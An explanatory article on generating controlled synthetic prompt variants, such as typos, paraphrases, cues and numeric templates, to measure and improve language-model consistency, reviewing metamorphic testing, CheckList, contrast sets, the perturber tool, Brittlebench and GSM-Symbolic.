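# Controlled synthetic variants for testing and improving the consistency of language models

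## What consistency means and why variants are made synthetically

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes a reply to a text called a prompt. The model is consistent when it gives the same answer to prompts that ask for the same thing. People ask the same question in many ways, with spelling mistakes, odd spacing and stray remarks, and most would expect the answer to stay the same. To test whether it does, researchers make copies of a question, each with a known change. They can later use the same copies to train a model to be more consistent.

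The question "A train travels at 60 km per hour for 3 hours. How far does it go?" has the answer 180 km. Here are five altered copies of the question.

| Change | New text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A typo | A train travles at 60 km per hour for 3 hours. How far does it go? | Still 180 km |
| A new layout | The same two sentences on separate lines, labelled "Facts" and "Question" | Still 180 km |
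| A paraphrase | What distance does a train cover in 3 hours at 60 km per hour? | Still 180 km |
| An irrelevant hint | A train travels at 60 km per hour for 3 hours. How far does it go? I think it's 200 km. | Still 180 km |
| A changed number | A train travels at 60 km per hour for 4 hours. How far does it go? | Now 240 km |

The starting question is the *original*. Each row holds a *variant*, a new version of the original made by a change called a *perturbation*. The *gold answer* is the answer that counts as correct in the test. The typo, layout, paraphrase and hint are *meaning-preserving perturbations*, which should not change the gold answer. The new number is an *answer-changing perturbation*, which should change it.

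The hint counts as a meaning-preserving change because the label concerns only the correct answer, and a user's guess doesn't affect how far the train goes, even though the hint adds a sentence with its own meaning. Text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it is called a *cue*. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle altered prompts, uses much the same criterion. It requires that the gold answer stay the same and that the prompt keep the information needed to reach it. Many real cases are harder to classify than these five.

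A *flip* occurs when a model's answer to a variant differs from its answer to the original. A flip after a typo is a fault, but the answer should change when the number does, so a model that still answers 180 km is wrong. *Consistency* is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the variants of one original, whether or not that answer is right. There are several ways to measure it.

### Consistently wrong, or just noisy

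A model that answers "120 km" to the original and to the first four variants is perfectly consistent. It is also wrong five times.

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) defined consistency separately from correctness. They gave models sentences with a blank at the end, such as "Seinfeld premiered on" and "Seinfeld originally aired on", and checked whether the model filled both blanks with the same television network. A model that answers NBC once and ABC once is inconsistent, while one that answers ABC both times is consistent, even though the correct answer is NBC. For comparison, they included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of fact in question, which makes it perfectly consistent without any knowledge of individual facts.

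If a question has a single right answer, two different answers can't both be right. So when a model changes its answer after a meaning-preserving perturbation, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the change doesn't show which. Average accuracy can miss these changes. If typos turn ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed.

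A flip can also be unrelated to the perturbation. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every candidate at each step. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Above zero, the program draws the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that this is why one prompt can get different answers on different runs. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so in theory it should give the same reply every time.

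In practice, the same prompt sometimes still produces different outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this remaining variation to the way servers group requests into batches. Batch size can alter the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds at each step, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which token the model selects when two are nearly tied.

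Differences between answers to exactly the same input are *repeat-run noise*, which can be measured by running the original again. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) calls this an identity control, and runs each sequence of tokens alone twice before running it in a batch. Without the second solo run, nobody could tell an effect of batching from ordinary variation. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, apply the same logic to perturbations. They used a fixed set of 150 tasks in which a model must produce a correctly formed call to a piece of software. One arm ran each task ten times at temperature zero with an unchanged prompt. The other ran four altered versions of each prompt, five times each. The spread in the second arm must exceed the spread in the first before anyone can attribute it to the altered prompts. Romanou and colleagues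 ran each prompt only once, so they treat their figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound, because it may include noise.

### Testing without an answer key

Measuring accuracy requires someone to supply a gold answer for every question. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that gaining confidence in a system can take millions of test inputs, and that teams who build on a ready-made model often have no labelled data of their own. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of checking whether an output is right. They have had a way to address it since 1998.

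Suppose a tester wants to check a program that computes sines to 100 digits, but doesn't know the correct digits of sin(1.234). Since sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, the tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu named the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester swaps the ends and runs the program again. If the program wrongly updates its running distances to points it has not yet visited, it will most likely make a different error when it starts from the other end, and the two distances will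 differ.

The method catches only faults that affect the two runs differently. A sine program that returns 0 for every input satisfies the relation, just as the model that always outputs "120 km" passes every consistency test. Passing is therefore weak evidence of correctness, although a failure proves that something is wrong.

Terragni writes the general form as R_i ⇒ R_o, meaning that if the two inputs stand in a certain relation, the two outputs must stand in a corresponding one. For a language model, the two inputs are the original and its variant. *LGMT* (2026), which applies the method to logical reasoning, counts a violation only when the relation between the inputs holds and the relation between the outputs fails. If a typo produces a different question, the first relation doesn't hold, so a changed answer is not evidence against the model. The method saves work because a tester states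 a relation once and can then apply it to any number of questions.

The relation need not be equality. A hotel search with an added price limit should return a subset of what the unlimited search returned, whatever that was. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two families. Write f for the model and g for a change to the input. An invariance demands f(g(x)) = f(x), the same answer as before. An equivariance demands f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the output. In the train question, g replaces 3 hours with 4, and g′ multiplies the distance by 4/3. A model that answers 150 km and then 180 km has broken the relation, and a tester can see as much without working out either distance. (150 km and then 200 km would pass, with both answers wrong.)

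Some faults are arguably hard or impossible to see without comparing a model's replies to variants of the same prompt. A reply that leans towards the user's stated belief can look sensible on its own. Readers can tell that the belief affected the answer only by comparing this reply with the model's reply to the same question with a different belief attached.

### CheckList and contrast sets

Two works from 2020 brought this style of testing into language processing, when the typical program being tested sorted texts into categories. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that takes two of its test types from metamorphic testing.

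An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the program's output. For example, if a program rates tweets to an airline as positive or negative, its rating should stay the same when the tester swaps two neighbouring letters, so that "thanks" becomes "thakns", or replaces Cuba with Canada. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output in a particular direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet, the rating must not become more positive. Both types of test only compare predictions with one another, so CheckList users can run them on unlabelled tweets.

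Whether a perturbation preserves the answer depends on the task as well as the edit. Swapping a place name doesn't change the answer in the airline task, but it does in another CheckList example, where a program decides if two questions are duplicates. Two questions about the population of England are duplicates, but if Turkey replaces England in one of them, they no longer are.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on perturbations that change the answer. Experts create a contrast set by making small edits to an item from an existing test, usually so that the gold answer changes. One item pairs a photograph of two dogs with a caption that describes it correctly. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes the caption false. Formally, the set is a sample from {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, the inputs x′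 within a small distance ε of the original x, each with its correct label y′. In practice, Gardner and colleagues used expert judgement instead of computing the distance d.

The variants were designed to expose shortcuts. In one well-known dataset, for example, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where it does. A model that has learned to treat those words as a sign that the sentence doesn't follow will score well on test items with the same pattern. It will do worse on a pair of items that share nearly all their words but have different answers.

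A contrast set is close to the opposite of an adversarial example, which changes the model's answer while the gold answer stays the same. Gardner and colleagues also wrote their items without using models, to avoid tailoring them to one model's weaknesses. Writing about 1,000 items took roughly a person-week, with a human deciding each new gold answer. They doubted that rules could replace people, because automatically changing an item so that it has a different answer tends to require a program that can already do the task. This is true for captions but much less so for train problems, where a formula gives the new distance.

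### Why collected questions rarely suffice

Logs of real questions seldom contain the pairs that a consistency test needs, because users rarely ask the same question in two ways that differ in only one respect. Someone who types carelessly may also write shorter messages, leave out details and ask about different subjects. If a model does worse on those messages, any of these differences could be the reason.

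Ribeiro and colleagues note that particular phenomena may be "underrepresented or confounded" in an existing dataset. Gardner and colleagues think it probably impossible to remove such gaps at the collection stage, since language varies in too many ways at once. Both were writing about research datasets, not about logs of users' questions, but the difficulty is the same or worse where nobody planned the collection at all. The practical way out is to keep the real question and manufacture its missing partner. (Manufactured text has habits of its own, which can distort a test in turn.)

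### What "controlled" requires

A synthetic variant is informative only if its maker controls it. The maker must change one known thing at a time, set the strength of the change, know what effect to expect, and be able to reproduce the variant.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool from IBM Research designed to apply exactly one of its 68 perturbations per call. One entry in the catalogue returns the text unchanged, as the reference condition. Users can combine perturbations by chaining calls, but the order matters. Capitalising each word and then deleting the space turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives a different string.

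However, even a single edit changes more than one thing. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) consider a test that swaps "male" for "female" in a description of a patient. The swap changes both the patient's gender and the words and tokens the model receives. Statisticians who study causation call this a compound treatment. A more careful edit wouldn't solve this, because changing the gender always requires changing the wording. Yang and colleagues instead add a comparison, mainly a paraphrase that keeps the gender the same and changes a similar share of the tokens. If the paraphrase flips as many answers as the swap, the flips are not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

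Testers must record a perturbation's expected effect before running the model. Otherwise, they can dismiss any unwelcome change in the model's answer by deciding afterward that the question had changed. Tran marks a perturbation as in scope when a real user could plausibly produce it without changing the meaning. Eight other perturbations fall outside this scope, including some that plant hidden instructions in the text, so a consistency test can leave them out.

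A flip rate (the share of answers that change) for "typos" means little without the strength of the perturbation, because one typo in a question and a typo in every word are different tests. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) therefore computes a separate flip rate at each strength. Strength also matters when a tester compares two perturbations. Yang and colleagues ask for a paraphrase whose share of altered tokens is within half a percentage point of the gender swap's. If fifty attempts fail to produce one, they take the closest that does not exceed the target, so that an overly heavy paraphrase cannot mask a real effect of gender.

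Variants made by rules are easier to reproduce than variants written by a language model. For rule-based perturbations, Tran's tool returns the identical variant whenever the text, the perturbation, its settings and the seed (the number that starts the random generator) are the same. Sixteen other rewrites, including paraphrases, call a language model. Tran does not guarantee identical variants for these because the model can respond to the same request in different words, so repeating a study that used them requires the stored variants. Even for simple edits, naming the type of edit is not enough, because two studies that both report on "typos" may have changed the text in different ways, in which case their results are not comparable.

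## When two inputs should get the same answer

A change in a model's answer counts against it only if the correct answer stayed the same. Anyone who runs a consistency test must therefore first decide which variants are equivalent to their originals, and researchers use at least three criteria for this. The criteria lead to the same conclusion about a doubled space, but to different conclusions about added personas, double negatives and several other routine perturbations.

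### Three criteria

The oldest criterion, from logic and linguistics, is that two sentences have the same *truth conditions*, meaning the circumstances in which they are true. "The train left before the bus" and "The bus left after the train" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they have the same literal content. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trace the idea to the logicians Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church and Richard Montague. They derive from it what they call semantic invariance, the principle that a rational system should give equivalent outputs for two texts with identical truth conditions.

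Romanou and colleagues use the looser gold-answer criterion described earlier. It allows the hint "I think it's 200 km", even though the hint adds a claim about the user and so changes the prompt's truth conditions. The criterion also requires the prompt to keep the information needed to answer it. Otherwise, a variant could omit the speed while the test file still listed 180 km as the gold answer.

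This criterion applies only to tasks with a gold answer, which excludes requests such as writing a letter of condolence. It also admits variants that are harder than the original. If the train covers "1 km per minute for 10,800 seconds", no information is missing and the answer is still 180 km, but a model that changes its answer may have failed to convert the units rather than been misled by the new wording.

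The remaining option is to ask a judge whether the two texts mean the same thing. The judge can be a person or an *LLM judge*, a language model used to compare meanings or check answers. This works for any text, even without a gold answer. But the judge may reject a variant that changes the meaning but not the correct answer, and the result depends on how the judge interprets "the same".

### Hard cases

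Suppose the train question begins with "You are a retired engine driver" or "Please help, my job depends on this". Neither addition changes the distance, so both pass the gold-answer criterion. Truth conditions are less useful here, because the persona is an instruction, which can't be true or false, and the plea adds a new claim. LLM judges often rate the message as changed. Tran found low same-meaning rates for perturbations that put this kind of frame before the text, and considers those ratings reasonable. In open-ended tasks, the frame can be information relevant to the answer. A nurse who mentions her job when asking how a vaccine works should get a different explanation from the one a child gets.

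Reordering premises doesn't change what logically follows from them, but reordering ordinary prose can change what readers infer, because they tend to assume that events happened in the order they are told. "She took the pill and fell ill" suggests that the pill made her ill, while "She fell ill and took the pill" does not. Tran's tool leaves this kind of rewriting to a language model, which must reorder or invert the framing while keeping the task and the answer the same. In one of the printed examples, a question that begins "What is the capital of France" becomes one that begins "Why did the capital of France", and the LLM judge accepted the pair as having the same meaning. Tran shortens the text for display, so the full questions aren't shown, but the answer to the second is probably not Paris.

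Two negations cancel in logic, but not always in speech. Someone who is "not unhappy" may be less than happy. When a yes-or-no question contains two negatives, people who agree about the facts may also disagree about whether to answer yes or no.

Pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, explains some of these differences. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners infer a speaker's intentions from how the speaker phrases things. Subasic and colleagues apply this to two instructions for grading a chatbot's reply, which they treat as having the same content. One asks whether the reply is "understandable", and the other asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". The longer wording can suggest that the grader shouldn't take comprehension for granted, and a grader who infers this will apply a stricter standard. On this account, some apparent inconsistency is a reasonable response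 to the difference in wording.

A typo that produces another word can change the correct answer, but it doesn't always. One of Tran's variants reads "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" Any reader can tell that "off" should be "of", and the answer (wind) stays the same. If "now" becomes "not", the sentence is still fluent but its meaning reverses, and a reader who never saw the original can't tell there was a typo. A typo that turns 3 hours into 8 hours also changes the answer. Romanou and colleagues keep their typo generator out of equations and mathematical expressions for this reason.

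### When the client's own answer changes

In those cases a careful reader can usually tell from the two texts whether they should get the same answer. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the texts are not enough. An AI financial adviser asks how much risk a client will accept and recommends a share of savings to hold in stocks. People often answer the risk question differently when asked again. In an American survey that interviewed 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009, 41% changed their choice among the four possible answers. In a European study, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 on two occasions six months apart, and 36% moved by two points or more.

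Bakshi and colleagues gave seven language models the profiles of 800 households from the American survey, once with each household's 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 answer, and kept every other fact fixed. The recommended stock share moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose risk answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Noise between repeated runs was far smaller, at 0.6 to 4.2 points.

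When a client answers differently in two interviews, the two prompts have different truth conditions, and a judge of meaning would also call them different. There is no gold answer. But a client whose attitude never changed, and who ticked another box because of mood or a news story, could fairly complain about receiving very different advice. Other clients really had changed their minds, perhaps because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, and their advice should change.

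Classical test theory, the statistics of imperfect questionnaires, offers a compromise. Write the stated answer as x = t + e, where t is the client's true attitude and e is noise. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in x that comes from t, and Bakshi and colleagues estimate it by the correlation between the two interviews, 0.47. Facts such as age and wealth already predict a share R² = 0.21 of the variation. The weight that the answer deserves, given those facts, is

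λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

When a client moves by one level on the questionnaire, the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude should therefore move by a third of a level. The adviser should take the change into account without following it fully, so neither "should stay the same" nor "should change" describes this perturbation.

By this benchmark, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. These figures depend on how well the benchmark captures each model's own rule for turning attitude into advice, which Bakshi and colleagues approximate by telling the model that the risk answer is very reliable. They also depend on ρ, the answer's true reliability. If ρ were 0.8, six models would still move their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times too far, but the excess for Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be too small to distinguish from zero. Comparing the two prompts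 therefore can't show whether the advice is inconsistent unless we also know how reliable people's risk answers are.

### How researchers check variants

Human annotators are the usual standard. Romanou and colleagues had three experts compare variants with their originals for the four perturbations most likely to do damage: typos, deleted stop words (common words such as "of"), merged words and split words. The experts labelled 35 cases for each perturbation in each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and agreed with one another 89% of the time. Human checking is slow, and an annotator who can see the original knows what a garbled variant was supposed to say. The model sees only the variant, so this kind of check probably passes too many variants.

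People can also agree that two instructions are equivalent and then apply them differently. Subasic and colleagues asked annotators to rate whether pairs of paraphrased grading instructions required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. Ten other annotators then graded 650 items with the paraphrased instructions. Their agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

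LLM judges cost much less, but their verdicts depend on how their instructions are worded. Subasic and colleagues ran five language models as graders, each with five versions of the same instructions. When a model received one version five times, agreement between its verdicts (kappa) was 0.89. Across the five versions, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or to an average of 0.40 according to its results table. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but both figures are far below those for repeated runs and for people. Most of these graders scored the quality of replies rather than checking variants. The task closest to an equivalence check was rating how much content two texts share, and its kappa averaged 0.39.

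A judge model can also have the same tendencies as the generator. In Romanou and colleagues' test, GPT-4o both wrote and graded the paraphrases. Three human experts also graded them, and about 98% of their ratings were in the top two of five grades.

*Embedding similarity* needs no judge. A program trained to give similar lists of numbers to texts about similar things turns each text into a long list, called an embedding. The tester then scores the angle between two lists, with 1 meaning that they point the same way. Romanou and colleagues report an average score of 0.962 between originals and variants, excluding paraphrases. But the score can stay high when the question changes, because the text may still be about the same subject.

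Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, studied systems that look up documents before answering. They intended their perturbations to keep each question's meaning the same or very similar. For one kind of variant, though, they instructed GPT-4o to make each question "unclear to answer", for example by replacing "rapper" with "artist". They checked the results only with embedding similarity and with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. By embedding similarity, the variants with harmless chatter added were further from their originals than the deliberately unclear ones were.

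On one set of questions, a search program's recall (the share of relevant documents that appear in its top five results) fell from 71.8% to 66.9% with the chatter and to 64.5% with the unclear wording. Part of the second drop may be due to fragility, but part must come from questions that no longer identify what the user wanted, and separating the two requires reading the questions. Subasic and colleagues likewise found that the embedding similarity of two grading instructions barely predicted whether they led to the same grades (the correlation was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero).

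*Edit distance* counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length. It measures only the size of a change, so turning "now" into "not" counts as one substitution, while a faithful paraphrase may replace almost every character. Tran uses it to guard against a judge that approves pairs only because they are nearly identical, which requires a measure that doesn't simply track the judge's verdicts. Across Tran's perturbations, embedding similarity correlated with the judge's same-meaning rate at 0.57 and edit distance at −0.37. Tran calls the second figure nearly orthogonal, but it is a moderate correlation. Edit distance is still the more independent of the two measures.

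### Why one study finds 99.8% and another 67%

Romanou and colleagues conclude that 99.8% of their variants preserve the information needed to answer. Tran, whose tool produces many of the same perturbations, reports an average same-meaning rate of 0.67, but the two studies have very different designs.

| | Romanou and colleagues | Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Can a reader still reach the same gold answer? | Do the two texts mean the same? |
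| LLM judge | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Material | 2,400 variants of questions from six benchmarks | 313 pairs made from six short texts |
| Perturbations | Typos, deleted stop words, merged words, split words | Many families, from spacing to paraphrases and emotional pleas |
| Result | 99.8% preserved | 0.67 on average for in-scope perturbations, 0.15 for the others |

Tran's average mixes dissimilar families, so it depends mostly on which families the catalogue contains. Changes to layout, to conventions such as quotation marks, and to the padding around a text all scored 1.00, while edits to words scored 0.74. Look-alike characters and added frames scored low, which Tran expected. Rewrites of JSON Schema, a technical data format, also scored low, because only one or two of the six texts were in that format. Tran describes the six texts as a smoke test, a quick trial that the machinery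 works, and not as a validated ranking of perturbations.

The 0.15 figure comes from the out-of-scope perturbations, which serve as a negative control because they change the content. It shows that the judge doesn't approve everything. Romanou and colleagues report no such control for their word-level check, so a reader can't tell from the 99.8% alone how often GPT-5 would notice real damage.

The fairest comparison is between Tran's 0.74 for edits to words and the 99.8%, since both cover typos, deleted stop words, merges and splits. Much of that gap probably comes from the question the judge was asked. A judge can see a sentence full of typos as a different message even though anyone could still answer it.

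The 99.8% also covers only word-level perturbations, not personas or emotional pleas. The paper's main text describes the LLM judge as checking every type of perturbation, but the appendix counts 100 cases for each of four word-level types in each of six benchmarks, or 2,400 in total. The judge rejected five cases. In some, the perturbation had broken up a phrase such as "greater than", and in others it had deleted an "of" or a "to" that linked two quantities. All five came from two benchmarks and two types of perturbation, so up to four of the 100 cases in a single combination of benchmark and type could be invalid while the average stays at 0.2%.

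The experts seem to have been stricter than the judge. Romanou and colleagues report that the two agreed in 94% of cases, but not what share of variants the experts rejected. If the judge rejected about 0.2% of the experts' sample, as it did overall, it can account for very few of the disagreements. Nearly all the rest must be variants that an expert rejected and the judge passed, which puts the experts' rejection rate near 6%. (The inference fails if the sample contained extra, deliberately damaged items, as the experts' sample of paraphrases did.)

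### What invalid variants do to the flip rate

Even a modest share of invalid variants can account for most of the flips a tester counts. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 variants, and 100 are invalid because the perturbation changed the correct answer. The model changes its answer on 5% of the 900 valid variants, which gives 45 flips. It also changes its answer on 80% of the invalid ones, as it should, which gives another 80. The tester counts 125 flips and reports an inconsistency rate of 12.5%, two and a half times the true rate of 5%.

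In general, if v is the invalid share, a the flip rate on valid variants and b the flip rate on invalid ones, the measured rate is

m = (1 − v)a + vb.

With the same a and b, an invalid share of 0.2% gives a measured rate of 5.2%, while 6% gives 9.5%. A third of Tran's pairs failed the meaning check. Many of these would keep their gold answer, but if all of them were invalid in this sense, the rate would be 30%. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the invalid share, which many studies estimate roughly or not at all.

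The error can also reverse a comparison between models. A second model might flip on 8% of valid variants but on only 30% of invalid ones, because it often fails to detect that the question has changed. Its measured rate would be 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 10.2%. It would look more consistent than the first model, whose measured rate is 12.5%, even though it is worse on both kinds of variant.

Keeping only the variants that changed the model's answer increases the share that are invalid. In the example, 80 of the 125 flips come from invalid variants, so a researcher who selects this way ends up with a collection that is 64% invalid. Adversarial attack algorithms do the same, since they search for edits that make a model fail, and changing the correct answer is an easy way to succeed.

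*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) is a benchmark built from the output of such algorithms. Automatic filters and then human annotators screened the generated examples. For most algorithms, the filters removed more than 85% of the examples, and the share of attacks that both fooled a model and survived curation was always below 11%. The paper concludes that the algorithms tend to produce invalid examples, which either change the original meaning or are too ambiguous for annotators to agree on.

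The 85% includes many examples that may have been valid. Around 60–80% of all examples were removed for low transferability, which means they fooled the model they were made for but not others. Of every 100 examples, 20 to 40 passed the transferability check and 15 were kept in the end, so later checks removed 5 to 25, or between a quarter and five-eighths of those that had passed. That is still a high rate, but the examples came from 2021 algorithms that searched for failures, so we can infer little from it about a program that adds typos at random.

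The same arithmetic suggests a cheap remedy. A tester who can't afford to check all 1,000 variants can check the 125 that flipped. Discarding the 80 invalid ones leaves 45 flips among 920 variants, or 4.9%, very close to the true 5%. The checkers should not see the model's answers, or they may excuse a flip by deciding that the question was unclear. (A variant can also be valid and still resemble nothing that a user would type, which is a separate problem.)

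### Why some answers must change

Even perfectly validated meaning-preserving variants cannot catch a model that always answers "120 km" or one that ignores part of its input. Answer-changing variants expose both, but the tester has to check that the answer changed in the right way, since a model that replies at random would also give a new one. These variants need validation too. For example, replacing "3 hours" with "180 minutes" changes the number but not the distance.

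Bakshi and colleagues show that one kind of variant can be misleading without the other. They tried to make the models' advice more stable by adding a warning to the prompt that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different answer two years later. To see what else the warning did, they wrote three scenarios for each of 200 households. In the first, the client repeats an earlier answer and confirms that nothing has changed. In the second, the client gives an answer one level away and, when asked, admits to having picked the wrong statement. In the third, the client gives that same new answer and says the change is deliberate. The advice should stay the same in the second scenario and change in the third.

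When the models had to advise without asking questions, the second and third scenarios were the same prompt, so no adviser could have told them apart. The recommended stock share moved by an average of 33.5 points in both. With the warning, the unwanted movement fell to 17.8 points, but the response to a deliberate change also fell, to 52% of its former size. The models had mostly become less responsive to the client, whether the client was right or wrong. A test made only of mistaken answers would have missed this and shown a clear success.

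A clarifying question worked much better. When the prompt included a short exchange in which the adviser asked about the new answer and the client explained it, the unwanted movement fell to 1.9 points, while the response to a deliberate change grew slightly, to 1.12 times its former size. This is a best case because the replies were scripted and unambiguous, but it suggests that the models lacked information rather than the ability to keep their advice steady.

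A perturbation can also shift the answers themselves while both of these measures still look good. In the main audit, the warning raised the average recommendation for clients who wanted no financial risk from 4% in stocks to 22%. Bakshi and colleagues therefore needed a third measurement, and they set its threshold before collecting any answers. For a client who had never wavered, the clarifying exchange had to change the advice by less than 3 percentage points. Six of the seven models met that condition. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which recommended 2.8 points less in stocks, with a margin of error that extended past the limit.

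## How variants are generated under control

A *generator* is the program or model that produces variants. Testers use rules that edit letters and spaces, templates that take new numbers and compute the new answer, and language models that rewrite the text. These generators differ in how precisely the tester can specify the change and how sure the tester can be of the variant's gold answer.

### Seeded rules

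A rule-based generator is ordinary code that edits text without analysing its meaning. In IBM's perturber, every perturbation goes through one function, perturb(text, name, params, seed), where name selects one perturbation and params contains its settings. For example, when Tran applied "realistic_typos" to "Which is a chemical change?", the output was "hWahc is a chemical change?"

The 68 perturbations fall into 11 families. Most are plain rules, but those in the context, paraphrasing and reasoning families call a language model.

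| Family | Example of a perturbation |
|---|---|
| Control | Return the text unchanged |
| Word level | Write 1000 as 1,000 |
| Character | Drop some vowels, so that "hello" becomes "hll" |
| Formatting | Turn a numbered list into a bulleted one |
| Schema | Reorder the fields in a JSON Schema |
| Normalisation | Replace "e.g." with "for example" |
| Padding | Add blank lines before and after the text |
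| Context | Put an urgent plea in front of the text |
| Paraphrasing | Translate the text into another language and back |
| Reasoning | Restate the question with a double negative |
| Adversarial | Hide an instruction in invisible characters |

Before every call, perturber restarts its random generator from the seed. Otherwise, the typos in the tenth question would depend on how many random numbers the first nine had used. The default seed is 0, which makes studies easier to compare. But everyone who keeps the default tests the same misspellings, and a model may do unusually well or badly on those, so several seeds are needed to support a claim about typos in general.

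A caller can control how strongly a variant changes the text, for example by choosing how many blank lines to add or which language a round-trip translation passes through (Tran notes that a more distant language changes the text more). These settings have no common scale, so nobody can say how many blank lines equal one typo. Counting altered characters doesn't provide one, because models process text as tokens. In Tran's examples, doubling spaces raised one question from 7 tokens to 9, while changing "of" to "off" left another at 20.

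The order of chained calls matters because each perturbation works on the previous one's output. Suppose one perturbation contracts "do not" to "don't" and another deletes apostrophes. Applying the contraction first turns "do not" into "dont". In the reverse order, the result is "don't", because there is no apostrophe to delete until the contraction is applied. If researchers report only the names of the two perturbations, readers cannot tell which variant the model received.

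For direct comparison with Romanou and colleagues, perturber offers an optional set of ten perturbations that run their original code. Tran also wrote a separate version of each, so a user can run both with the same seed and compare the outputs byte by byte.

A rule controls the letters exactly, but the result can still be unrealistic. Tran modelled the typos on real typing mistakes, such as keyboard slips and transposed letters, yet one variant reads "Whaft best describeSS skin?" Few people would make both of those mistakes in a four-word question and leave them uncorrected.

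A rule also cannot guarantee that the task stays the same. A JSON Schema describes the fields that a structured reply must contain, and the order of the fields does not affect which replies are valid. However, software that forces a model's reply to fit a schema often writes the fields in the listed order. If a perturbation moves "answer" ahead of "reasoning", the model must answer before it has written any reasoning, which makes the task harder.

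### Templates and programs

Templates, unlike the rules above, can provide a new gold answer when a number changes. They replace the names and numbers in a question with variables, and a program computes the answer from those variables.

*AdaR* (Lai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives this example problem. In a group of 157 students, 23 like video games, 41 like volleyball, and the rest like either hiking or painting. Twice as many like painting as like volleyball. How many like hiking?

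Write T for the total, G for the video gamers and V for the volleyball players. There are 2V painters, so the number of hikers is

H = T − G − V − 2V = T − G − 3V.

The original numbers give 157 − 23 − 123 = 11, which matches the gold answer. The generator can now draw new numbers, put them into the text and run the formula.

| | T | G | V | H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 157 | 23 | 41 | 11 | – |
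| First sample | 183 | 42 | 25 | 66 | Keep |
| Second sample | 150 | 30 | 45 | −15 | Reject |

The first sample is a variant from Lai and colleagues' paper. The second is invented, and it is impossible because no group can contain −15 hikers. Its three numbers are each reasonable alone but not together, so the template needs a condition that links the variables (here T ≥ G + 3V).

Other problems need a condition to ensure the answer is a whole number. If the remaining students split equally between hiking and painting, the formula becomes H = (T − G − V)/2. With T = 184, G = 42 and V = 25, this gives 58.5 hikers, so the generator must reject that sample too.

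A program can reproduce the original answer and still be wrong. Suppose its author copied "82 painters" from a worked solution and left it as a fixed number. The program then computes T − G − V − 82, which still gives 11 for the original but gives 34 instead of 66 for the first sample. One such mistake puts a wrong gold answer on almost every variant of the question, so a model that solves the variants correctly will seem inconsistent.

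### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, changes the names and numbers in problems from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 grade-school maths problems. Because GSM8K is public, models may have seen its test questions in training, and the changes prevent them from succeeding by repeating memorised answers.

The team wrote templates for 100 of the problems, with a permitted range for each variable and conditions such as divisibility. Automated checks confirmed that no original value remained in the template, that the original values met every condition, and that they produced the original answer. People then read ten random samples per template. Each template produced 50 variants, which gave 50 versions of the 100-question test. After running the models, the team rechecked any question that fewer than two models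 had answered correctly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and found that their scores varied between the versions. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was noticeably above the middle of the range. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In a separate test, adding a sentence that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. They hypothesised that current models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

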